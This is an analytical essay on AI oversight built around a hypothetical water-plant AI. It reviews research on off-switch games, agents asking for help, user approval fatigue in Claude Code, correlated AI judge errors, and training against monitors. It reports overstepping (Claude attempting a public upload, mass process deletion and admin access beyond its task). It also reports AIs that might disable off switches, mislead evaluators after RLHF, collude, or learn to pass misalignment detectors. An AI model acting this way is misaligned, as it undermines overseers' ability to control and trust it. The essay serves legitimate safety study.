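| Medium | 14 | 6 | 1,000 | 254 hours |
| Low | 19 | 1 | 4,000 | 1,005 hours |

Changing the level reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To make fewer of both, the AI has to get better at telling which plans it should ask about. It also needs a reason to ask, since asking takes time and the engineer may refuse.

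### Why an AI would wait for permission

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied that reason with a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure how much the action is worth to her.

Suppose the AI thinks the strange dosing sequence has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the town and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −30.

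| AI's choice | If the sequence is good | If it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for an engineer who always judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is better than acting by 6, the average harm the engineer prevents. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, so the AI has no reason to disable its off switch.

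Real engineers make mistakes. If d and s are again the engineer's chances of refusing a bad plan and approving a good one, waiting is worth

8 × s − 6 × (1 − d).

If d is 0.6 and s is 0.7, this comes to 3.2, so the AI should still ask. If she refuses a fifth of all plans at random, it comes to 1.6, and the AI does better by acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

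The AI's confidence matters just as much. If it puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent instead of 20, acting is worth 9.6 and a perfect judge would add only 0.3. Even an engineer who caught every bad plan would have to approve at least 97 per cent of the good ones to make asking worthwhile. When the AI's belief about the action's worth follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

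σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(override),

where E[π′] is how steeply, on average, the person's chance of approving rises with the action's true worth, and P(override) is the chance that she overrules what the AI would otherwise have done. The gain therefore grows with the AI's uncertainty and with how closely her approvals follow the facts.

A developer could make an AI extremely unsure so that it always asks, but this would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but reduced its usefulness, especially when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an under-confident one will be ineffective.

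They also point out that in their model the person is the AI's only source of information about the goal. If there were another source, the AI might gain by disabling its off switch, consulting that source and then deciding for itself.

### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows what the action is worth, but the duty engineer doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation. The AI and the person still want exactly the same thing, and the person is perfectly rational.

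In the paper's main example, an AI helps someone delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code compatible with one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her version | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
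| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she approves. The average result is 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the legacy code is worth 1 on average. When the AI does ask, she can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average rises to 1.75, which is higher than with any other pair of strategies.

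The AI gains by not asking about legacy code because its silence makes its other questions more informative. It also accepts some harm, since on version 2.0 it runs legacy code the person would have refused if she had known what it was.

Garber and colleagues prove results for two extreme cases. The AI can always defer without loss when the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and it never needs to ask when it knows everything relevant that the person knows. An AI that understood both the water and the town's wishes better than the engineer would have no reason to consult her, provided it was right about how much it knew.

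Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can make the AI ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI should ask about both kinds of code when the person sees only the first digit of her version number. When she sees the whole number, it should ask about one kind and run the other without asking, and the average result improves from 1 to 4/3.

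Better communication can also make the AI defer either more or less. If the AI could convey everything it had observed to the engineer, it could always defer, which is roughly what debate and amplification aim for. But when the channel is limited, allowing the AI one extra message can take it from always asking to almost never asking. So the AI might ask the engineer fewer questions when she has better help.

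That is not necessarily bad, though it makes the number of questions a poor measure of safety. In this model, more information or communication never lowers the average result when both sides play as well as possible. But if the person ignores what the AI's decision to ask implies about its information, giving her more information can make the average result worse. The AI could then have a reason to keep her less informed, even though they share the same goals.

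### A game with two decisions

In these models the person always answers, and answering carries no penalty. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds penalties and repeated decisions. At each step, an AI with a fixed policy proposes an action and chooses whether to "play" (carry it out) or "ask", while a person simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees. Overman and Bayati gave her no way to override an AI that plays because they wanted to study what would lead an AI to defer voluntarily.

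Their main theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy doesn't harm the person. Write V(AI) and V(person) for the two players' long-run values. The game has to be a Markov potential game, which means that both values contain a shared part, Φ:

V(AI) = Φ + a term that the AI's own policy can't change

V(person) = Φ + a term that the person's own policy can't change.

The other condition is that the person's separate term must not fall when the AI switches from asking to acting. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption because it fits cases where questions are a burden. If the AI stops asking in one situation and benefits, Φ must have risen or stayed level, since the AI's separate term hasn't changed. The person's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in her separate term. Neither is negative, so she can't be worse off.

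Suppose the AI at the plant stops asking about routine pump adjustments. If Φ rises by 2 and the engineer saves effort worth another 0.5, she gains 2.5. But if answering questions had kept her skills in practice, and she loses 3 without that practice, she ends up 0.5 worse off. The ask-burden assumption would then fail, and CISA's warning about fading manual skills suggests that this could happen in real plants.

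A designer can satisfy both conditions by giving the AI and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then almost trivial, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge, because whatever benefits one player benefits the other equally. If the rewards differ slightly, by a private amount of at most κ per step for each player, then the person may lose up to

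4κ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight that each step's reward carries relative to the step before. With a κ of 0.01 and a γ of 0.99, the possible loss is 4, or 400 times the private difference. The guarantee is therefore quite sensitive to small errors in the reward, and the designer also has to specify which actions are unsafe.

Overman and Bayati tested the shared reward in a small grid world. They trained an agent to reach a goal, then put lava on its route and trained a second layer to decide when to ask. The simulated overseer knew nothing about the goal and picked random actions that avoided the lava. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the share of steps with intervention fell from about half to 28 per cent. This shows that an overseer far less capable than the agent can still be useful if she recognises danger. However, the agent learned where to ask by entering the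 lava during training and being penalised for it. A town can't let an AI learn from such mistakes with its drinking water.

Their larger test used 144 simulated office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as granting guests access to a smart lock without saying for how long. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model were trained to play the AI and its overseer. On 30 tasks held out from training, the AI asked in 99.4 per cent of risky situations and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. At those rates, the plant's AI would ask about nearly all 20 harmful plans and about 390 good ones, which is much better than any row of the invented table. But a model played the human overseer, and the test tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks. An AI that has learned to recognise familiar kinds of risk may still miss new ones.

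### Asking after the mistake

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent would ask for help in an unfamiliar situation. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but not in the test.

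Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor for help when it was unsure which action to take, for example when even its most probable action had a low probability. The mentor was another agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. The researchers set the threshold for asking from the agent's uncertainty during training, and tested five measures of uncertainty across 1,000 levels. Help improved the results with every measure, even when the agent rarely asked.

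But the agent mostly asked at the wrong time. It seldom asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level. It ran past the coin to the wall, found no coin there, and then asked repeatedly. Judged by the plant's threshold, these would count as questions about a harmful plan, but they would come after the water had left the plant.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, a program that compares each scene with those seen in training. It did barely better than the measures of uncertainty when it used the game's images. It improved when it used the agent's internal representation of each scene, but only did about as well as asking at random. Asking at random clearly beat all five measures of uncertainty, probably because it brought in the mentor early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

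To find out what the agent had failed to detect, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems to decide when to ask for help, this time on the test levels. One received the game's images and asked in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the original agent's internal representation. It asked in 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin visible and 13.4 per cent without it, mostly near ledges, where the mentor's help with a jump often led to a coin. They infer that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. In training, running right had always been enough, so the agent had no need to detect coins.

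No choice of threshold can fix this, because an AI can't become unsure about a feature it doesn't represent. The proofs about asking for help assume a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, but this agent's own state was no better a guide than chance. CoinRun is a simple game and the agent was small, so the result is weak evidence of how much a large language model represents. But it shows that competent behaviour in training is no evidence that an agent will ask in time.

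### Training a model to know what it knows

Developers can train for this ability directly. *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this by making copies of a language model depend on one another. One copy receives a factual question and passes it to two helpers, one able to search Wikipedia and the other able to search PubMed, a database of medical research. Each helper can answer confidently, search first, or give an answer marked as uncertain. The first copy then chooses a reply. The group receives a reward if the reply is correct, minus a small penalty for each search.

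Nobody labels the questions on which a helper ought to search or admit doubt. The helpers learn this because a confident wrong answer may mislead their partner and cost them all the reward. In a simplified version of the game, the better-informed helper should search when

α > β + δ,

where α is its chance of being right after a search, β its chance of being right without one and δ the cost of searching. This resembles the earlier rule for handing a decision to an expert. Searching the wrong source can even do harm: on medical questions, the untrained model's accuracy score fell from 0.41 to 0.37 when it searched Wikipedia.

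Training taught the model, which had searched almost every time, something about which help was useful. On questions about little-known subjects, the PubMed helper's search rate fell from 98 to 19 per cent and its score rose from 0.11 to 0.24. The search rate of the Wikipedia helper, whose source did suit those questions, fell from nearly 100 to 48 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

The learned threshold did not suit every new set of questions. On one set the model hadn't trained on, the Wikipedia helper searched 36 per cent of the time and scored 0.43, while the untrained model searched almost always and scored 0.52. A version trained directly on when to be confident searched only 13 per cent of the time and scored 0.37. So a model that has learned to avoid needless requests may ask too rarely when the questions change.

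The incentive to be honest was also easy to weaken. When the first copy could see which helper had sent each answer, it could judge answers by their source and rely less on how confident they sounded. The helpers then became worse at signalling doubt, although nobody had rewarded them for hiding it.

Eisenstein and colleagues switched off the option to ask other agents when they tested the final model, so their results cover searching and admitting doubt but not asking a person. They also needed correct answers to calculate the rewards. If no rater could judge a dosing plan, the developer wouldn't know whether to reward the AI for asking or for going ahead. If raters wrongly think the plan is good, they may teach the AI that its question was unnecessary.

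The model therefore learns to ask through training, as it learns its other behaviour. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) states that Anthropic trains its Claude models to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. Deference that relies on the AI's own judgement can't replace good training, because a poorly trained AI may not ask the questions that were supposed to make up for its poor training. A plant can reduce this dependence with fixed rules, such as requiring the engineer to approve any dose above a certain level. But fixed rules cover only the dangers that somebody listed, and they can produce many questions.

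### What deployed agents and their users do

The best published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This suggests the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

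In 35 per cent of the cases where the agent stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches. In 13 per cent it stopped to clarify a vague request, and in only 11 per cent to ask for approval before an action. Most of these questions were about what the user wanted or had access to, which users can answer even if they know less about programming than the agent does. Another Claude model sorted the cases, and Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the underlying conversations, so the percentages are approximate.

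Users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This approach is reasonable for code that a user can restore, but an interruption may come too late to prevent an irreversible action. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, were irreversible.

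Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attention more directly, an outside firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

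An engineer with this pattern could stop fewer harmful plans if the AI asked her more often. At the high level of doubt in the opening table, the AI asks her about 8 harmful plans, and at a refusal rate of 17 per cent she stops 1.4 of them. At the low level it asks her about 19, and at a refusal rate of 5 per cent she stops about 1. The extra questions would also take her nearly a thousand hours.

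The testers were not working on their own projects and their mistakes could do no damage, so professionals guarding a water supply would presumably take more care. But the dangerous commands were obvious. The testers failed to notice commands they could have understood, so the problem was not a capability gap, and expert help would not have made them read the commands.

An AI that asks too often can also end up not asking when it should, because people turn its questions off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying attention to what they approve, or who use a setting that skips every permission request. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

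Users treated plans differently, rejecting 39 per cent of those the agent presented for approval. They may often have rejected a plan for reasons unrelated to danger. Still, people seem to give more thought to an occasional question about the whole task than to a stream of questions about its steps, which is one reason to design fewer, larger requests.

Anthropic responded by having a classifier, a separate AI model, examine each action and block those it considers dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands the testers had reviewed, or 89 per cent, including 800 that they had approved. The testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have caught 943, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The agent may still ask the user for permission after a block, and manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty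 in a session.

Anthropic was testing a product it sells, but Simon Willison, a software developer who blogged about the results, agrees that constant requests for approval won't produce safe behaviour. He points out that the classifier would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

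The same publication describes three cases at Anthropic in which Claude tried to do more than staff had asked. When an upload to an internal drive failed, it tried to publish a report on a public website. In a long session, it tried to shut down about two thousand processes and delete others. When asked to set up read-only access to billing records, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped each action, and Claude then found a safer way or consulted the user.

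A non-specialist could have recognised each of these actions as excessive. The agent didn't ask because it treated permission for a task as permission for any means of completing it. Anthropic chose the cases to illustrate its classifier's successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often an agent oversteps or how often the classifier misses it. But they give developers a reason not to leave the decision to ask entirely to the agent doing the work.

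### A budget for each action

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris argues that discussions of oversight focus too much on actions that people could never understand. He expects a more common difficulty to be actions that people could understand, but only by spending far more time on each one than they have. The main constraint is then the time available for each action, and the purpose of scalable oversight is to get better judgements from the same amount of human time.

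For the water company, suppose a chemist has 40 hours a week to review 1,000 plans, of which 10 are harmful. She could spend 2.4 minutes on every plan or an hour on each of 40. For the table, suppose also that a quick look catches 15 per cent of harmful plans and an hour's study catches 90 per cent.

| Use of the 40 hours | Harmful plans she reviews | Harmful plans she catches |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes on every plan | 10 | 1.5 |
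| An hour on each of 40 random plans | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| An hour on each of 40 plans chosen by the AI, including 6 harmful ones | 6 | 5.4 |

Careful reviews are by far the worst choice if the AI's questions are no better than random, as they were in CoinRun, but the best choice if the AI selects well. The two approaches break even when the 40 plans include about 1.7 harmful ones, roughly four times as many as a random selection would. If help from AI critics cut the time for an equally good review from an hour to 15 minutes, the chemist could study 160 plans. If those included 8 of the harmful ones, she would catch 7.2, even though the AI's selection would be less precise.

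Shlegeris also separates throughput, the number of judgements people can make, from latency, the time each one takes to arrive. The chemist has time in a week to spend an hour on each of 40 plans, but a plan for a storm night may be needed in less than an hour. He notes that agents become less efficient if they have to stop for slow reviews, and that some kinds of training work less well when labels arrive late.

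Whether developers should train a model on a few expensive labels or many cheap ones depends on how much it learns from each. If a powerful model could learn nearly as much from 40 careful reviews as from 1,000 hurried ones, the chemist could teach it much more in a week, and developers could supervise subtler plans. Shlegeris considers this an extremely important open question. He thinks people often neglect the possibility that the best way to train such models will be to use far fewer labels than developers use now and spend far more on each.

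## Whether the two approaches fail together

A water company with one good chemist would probably have her rate sample plans while the developer trained the AI, and later answer the AI's questions about live plans. How much the second job adds depends on whether she then catches mistakes she missed the first time.

Suppose training leaves 1 per cent of the AI's actions harmful, and queries stop 80 per cent of those. The share of harmful actions that go ahead is then

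1% × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2%.

If the live check has the same blind spots as the training, it might stop only 20 per cent of the harmful actions that survive training, and 0.8 per cent go ahead. With the same training, that is four times as much harm as if the check stopped 80 per cent. The important figure is the share of these actions that the overseer stops, which a test of her skill on harmful plans in general doesn't measure.

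In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example. Ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and a disaster happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is one in ten, so a single safeguard that failed one time in a hundred would be better than all ten.

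### Training against a judge

Training can produce shared blind spots even if nobody intends it to, because it removes the errors the judge notices and leaves the ones she misses. The table shows this selection effect in an invented case.

| Kind of harmful plan | Share of all plans before training | How many of them the chemist catches | Share of all plans after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious fault | 4% | 95% | 0% |
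| Hidden fault | 1% | 20% | 1% |

Before training, the chemist catches 80 per cent of harmful plans. After training on her ratings, only the hidden faults remain, and she catches 20 per cent of them, although her skill has not changed. Either her live check or the training alone would let through harmful plans equal to 1 per cent of all plans. Using both lets through 0.8 per cent, so the second method adds very little to the first.

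The outcome could be worse than this, because an AI rewarded for approval may learn to hide faults instead of avoiding them. If training turned all the obvious faults into hidden ones, 5 per cent of plans would still be harmful and 4 per cent would get past her, four times as many as with no training.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured something close to this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. After this training, people approved more of the model's answers, but those answers were not necessarily more correct. Evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent on one set of question-answering tests and from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent on programming. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often when their answers were wrong, which suggests that much of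 the problem came from flaws in the reward.

This can happen without the AI plotting anything. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* likewise argues that optimising AI agents that do safety research for human approval concentrates their mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that some of these mistakes will be unlike any that people make, so experienced reviewers may not know to look for them.

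Some versions of debate require arguments that still hold when a small share of human judgments are wrong. A reader of *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* asked how anyone could measure that share on questions with no known answers. The selection effect makes this harder, because an error rate measured before training may be too low for the questions a trained AI steers people towards.

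### Conditions that defeat several methods

Dung and Mai tried to work out which alignment techniques share failure modes, which they define as conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They considered seven techniques: feedback from people, feedback from AI systems, debate, weak-to-strong supervision, iterated amplification, representation engineering (which alters a network's internal representations of concepts such as honesty) and Scientist AI (a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own). For each technique, they used the existing literature to argue whether each of seven conditions would undermine it. Their conclusions about two of the techniques follow.

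| Condition | Debate | Weak-to-strong supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Unclear | Not a failure mode |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Failure mode | Failure mode |
| AI systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Not a failure mode | Failure mode |
| AI systems collude | Failure mode | Failure mode |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas | Failure mode | Failure mode |
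| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Failure mode | Failure mode |
| Good behaviour in training generalises in dangerous ways | Failure mode | Failure mode |

The two methods therefore share five of the seven failure modes. Dung and Mai exempt debate from the problem of faked good behaviour. They reason that a successful debate would expose the deception, because formal results suggest that honest debaters win. I think this is a little generous, since the other conditions might prevent the debate from succeeding. Amplification does much better in their summary table, where it avoids five failure modes, but they concede in the text that the AI systems working on separate subquestions might deceive or collude. Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

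Dung and Mai call their conceptual analysis highly exploratory and uncertain. It includes no experiments and can't show how often two methods fail on the same case. A sudden jump in ability might defeat both debate and weak-to-strong supervision, but if they failed on different dosing plans, using both would still help. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and other safeguards that work while a system is in use, which they consider importantly different from the techniques on their list and therefore promising additions.

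The same list suggests that the kind of live query matters. An engineer who has to approve a plan has the same problem as a debate judge if judging plans is no easier than making them. If she takes over instead, neither that problem nor a sudden jump in the AI's abilities makes her own dosing worse. Requests to take over therefore share fewer weaknesses with training than requests for approval do. But both kinds of query depend on the AI to ask, and it learns to ask in training, so an AI that fakes good behaviour or generalises badly could defeat both the training and the check at once.

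### How often judges make the same mistakes

The obvious remedy is to use a different judge for the live check, and several experiments have measured how much AI judges differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as graders tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

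*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend towards similar mistakes among 130 models. It also tested how similarity affects weak-to-strong supervision, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they and their teachers initially made different mistakes. This link was much weaker, though still present, after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between student and teacher. Students trained by the weak teacher correctly answered 42 per cent of the questions that the teacher got right but a student trained on correct answers got wrong. The teacher evidently passed on some knowledge of its own, which it could not do if it and the student had the same gaps.

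A bigger panel of judges is less help than one might expect. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they carry roughly as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91 per cent of the time.

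Kohli found that the panel never clearly beat its best member on this task or on two related ones. That comparison slightly favors the best member, because nobody would know beforehand which one it was. People also disagree on many of the items, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, even though the models come from three companies. The correlation between the errors of leading commercial models and those of smaller, freely downloadable ones was only 0.07.

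These figures allow a rough estimate of what a second opinion is worth. If two judges each err at a rate of e, the chance that the second repeats an error by the first is

e + r × (1 − e).

With an e of 8 per cent and an r of 0.56, this comes to 60 per cent, so the second judge catches about 40 per cent of the first one's errors. If the errors were independent, it would catch 92 per cent. By a similar calculation, a small model that is right only 66 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, would catch about 55 per cent. The small model is the better safeguard in this respect because it makes different mistakes. But it would also dispute about a third of the first judge's correct verdicts, whereas the second leading model would dispute only 3 or 4 per cent, and this is a serious drawback in a plant where most plans are good.

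Hossain and colleagues' panels show the same trade-off. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, but on one of the two datasets a majority vote of the three commercial models was still more accurate. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors correlated with those of another kind of automated judge, although it tested only two judges of that kind.

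Human judges may differ from one another more than AI judges do. In Kohli's table, the human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges across the three tasks, though this comparison favours people because their own majority defines the right answer. The most important correlation for the plant is between the raters who trained the AI and the engineer on duty, and none of these studies measures it. It could be high if they all learned water treatment from the same textbooks.

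### Different information, and outcomes

Even the same judge may catch new errors if she has new information. When the chemist rated simulated plans, she knew nothing about tonight's river. If the simulation left out a contaminant and she can smell it in the sample on her desk, she can refuse a plan she would have approved in training. A judge's advantage in general knowledge should shrink as models improve, as Recchia and colleagues warned. Her knowledge of tonight's conditions may stay useful for longer, since general knowledge can't reveal what is in the river. But that advantage disappears if the plant gives the AI every reading the chemist gets. Even when she has extra information, she may not understand what it implies.

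Outcomes also provide different information. The morning's laboratory results don't depend on how convincing a plan looked, so training on them pushes the AI to produce water that passes the tests, and which errors survive no longer depends on what the chemist overlooks. But the tests miss some errors too, and results can't prevent the first irreversible error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that physicists have repeatedly corrected mistaken beliefs because they could test them. An overconfident judgement that an advanced AI is safe, though, might lead people to deploy it before any test showed that they were wrong.

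### Keeping live answers out of training

A developer could also refuse to train on the engineer's live answers, so that the AI gets no practice in satisfying her. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the benefit. Suppose only one training run in ten produces an aligned AI, and a developer has a test that 90 per cent of aligned AIs pass and 90 per cent of misaligned ones fail. If the developer keeps the test until the end and discards every AI that fails, the odds that a passing AI is aligned are

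(10 : 90) × (90 : 10) = 1 : 1,

or 50 per cent. If the developer instead rewards the AI for passing during training, and a misaligned AI needs only a tiny change to pass, the probability is probably still about 10 per cent. Training has then taught misaligned AIs to pass.

Keeping the test back is expensive, though. Only 18 per cent of runs would pass, so the developer would need five or six runs on average. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, gives the example of runs that cost $10 billion each, for a total of about $56 billion. It also argues that keeping a test back isn't always safer. If training on the test raised the share of aligned AIs from 10 to 60 per cent, the developer would do better than the 50 per cent it gets by keeping the test back, even if the test could no longer distinguish aligned AIs from misaligned ones. A comment on the reply adds that the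 runs aren't independent, because similar people devised all the training methods, so each failure is a reason to expect the next run to fail too.

Keeping live answers separate prevents the plant's AI from learning from them, which is a loss because they concern situations that training did not cover. Unlike Plaut and colleagues' agent, an AI that learned nothing from these answers would call the engineer about the same kind of muddy water in every storm, so her workload would not fall over time.

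If the company compromised by training on nine in ten of an engineer's answers and testing on the rest, the AI could still learn her blind spots in training and exploit them in the test. To prevent this, the company would have to keep all of one person's answers out of training. Even that may not be enough, because *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary evidence that training against one automated detector can weaken others that weren't used in training.

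Keeping live answers separate from training data also takes discipline. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, criticises Anthropic for accidentally training on its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. Developers want to keep this reasoning out of training so that it remains a reliable sign of what a model intends. A water company that stored live answers alongside its training data could easily make a similar mistake.

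### What a weak check is still worth

A weak check is still useful. If training leaves 1 per cent of plans harmful, a company that carries out 127,750 plans a year would have about 1,280 harmful ones, and a check that stops only 20 per cent of them would stop about 255. The town is safer with the engineer than without her, as long as she doesn't refuse too many good plans. The danger is that the company believes she stops 80 per cent of harmful plans, and so uses the AI in places where it wouldn't if it knew she stopped only 20 per cent.

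Live answers can also reveal what training got wrong. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that developers who can detect misalignment can study ways to prevent or remove it, and can try out fixes against their detectors. Suppose the AI has learned one particular mistake, and the engineer has a 20 per cent chance of noticing it each time. After ten such plans, the chance that she has refused at least one is

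1 − 0.8^10 = 89%.

A developer who investigates that refusal can look for the same fault in thousands of other plans, so a check that usually fails may still lead to a repair that protects every plant. This works only if the person checking the plans misses faults partly by chance. If she catches 20 per cent of harmful plans because she always notices one kind of fault and never notices the other four, every plan whose only fault is one of those four will get past her, however many she checks.

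The developer then has to decide how to use what it learns. Rewarding the AI for satisfying the engineer would start the selection effect again. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* accepts that training on imperfect signs of good behaviour partly rewards hidden misbehaviour, but tentatively argues that developers should be more open to it because it can also produce the behaviour they want. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends using a good test to find out which training methods produce bad AIs, then dropping those methods. At the plant, after the engineer's refusal, the developer could find out why its raters had approved such plans, and perhaps add the missing contaminant to the simulation, without giving the AI her answer to imitate.
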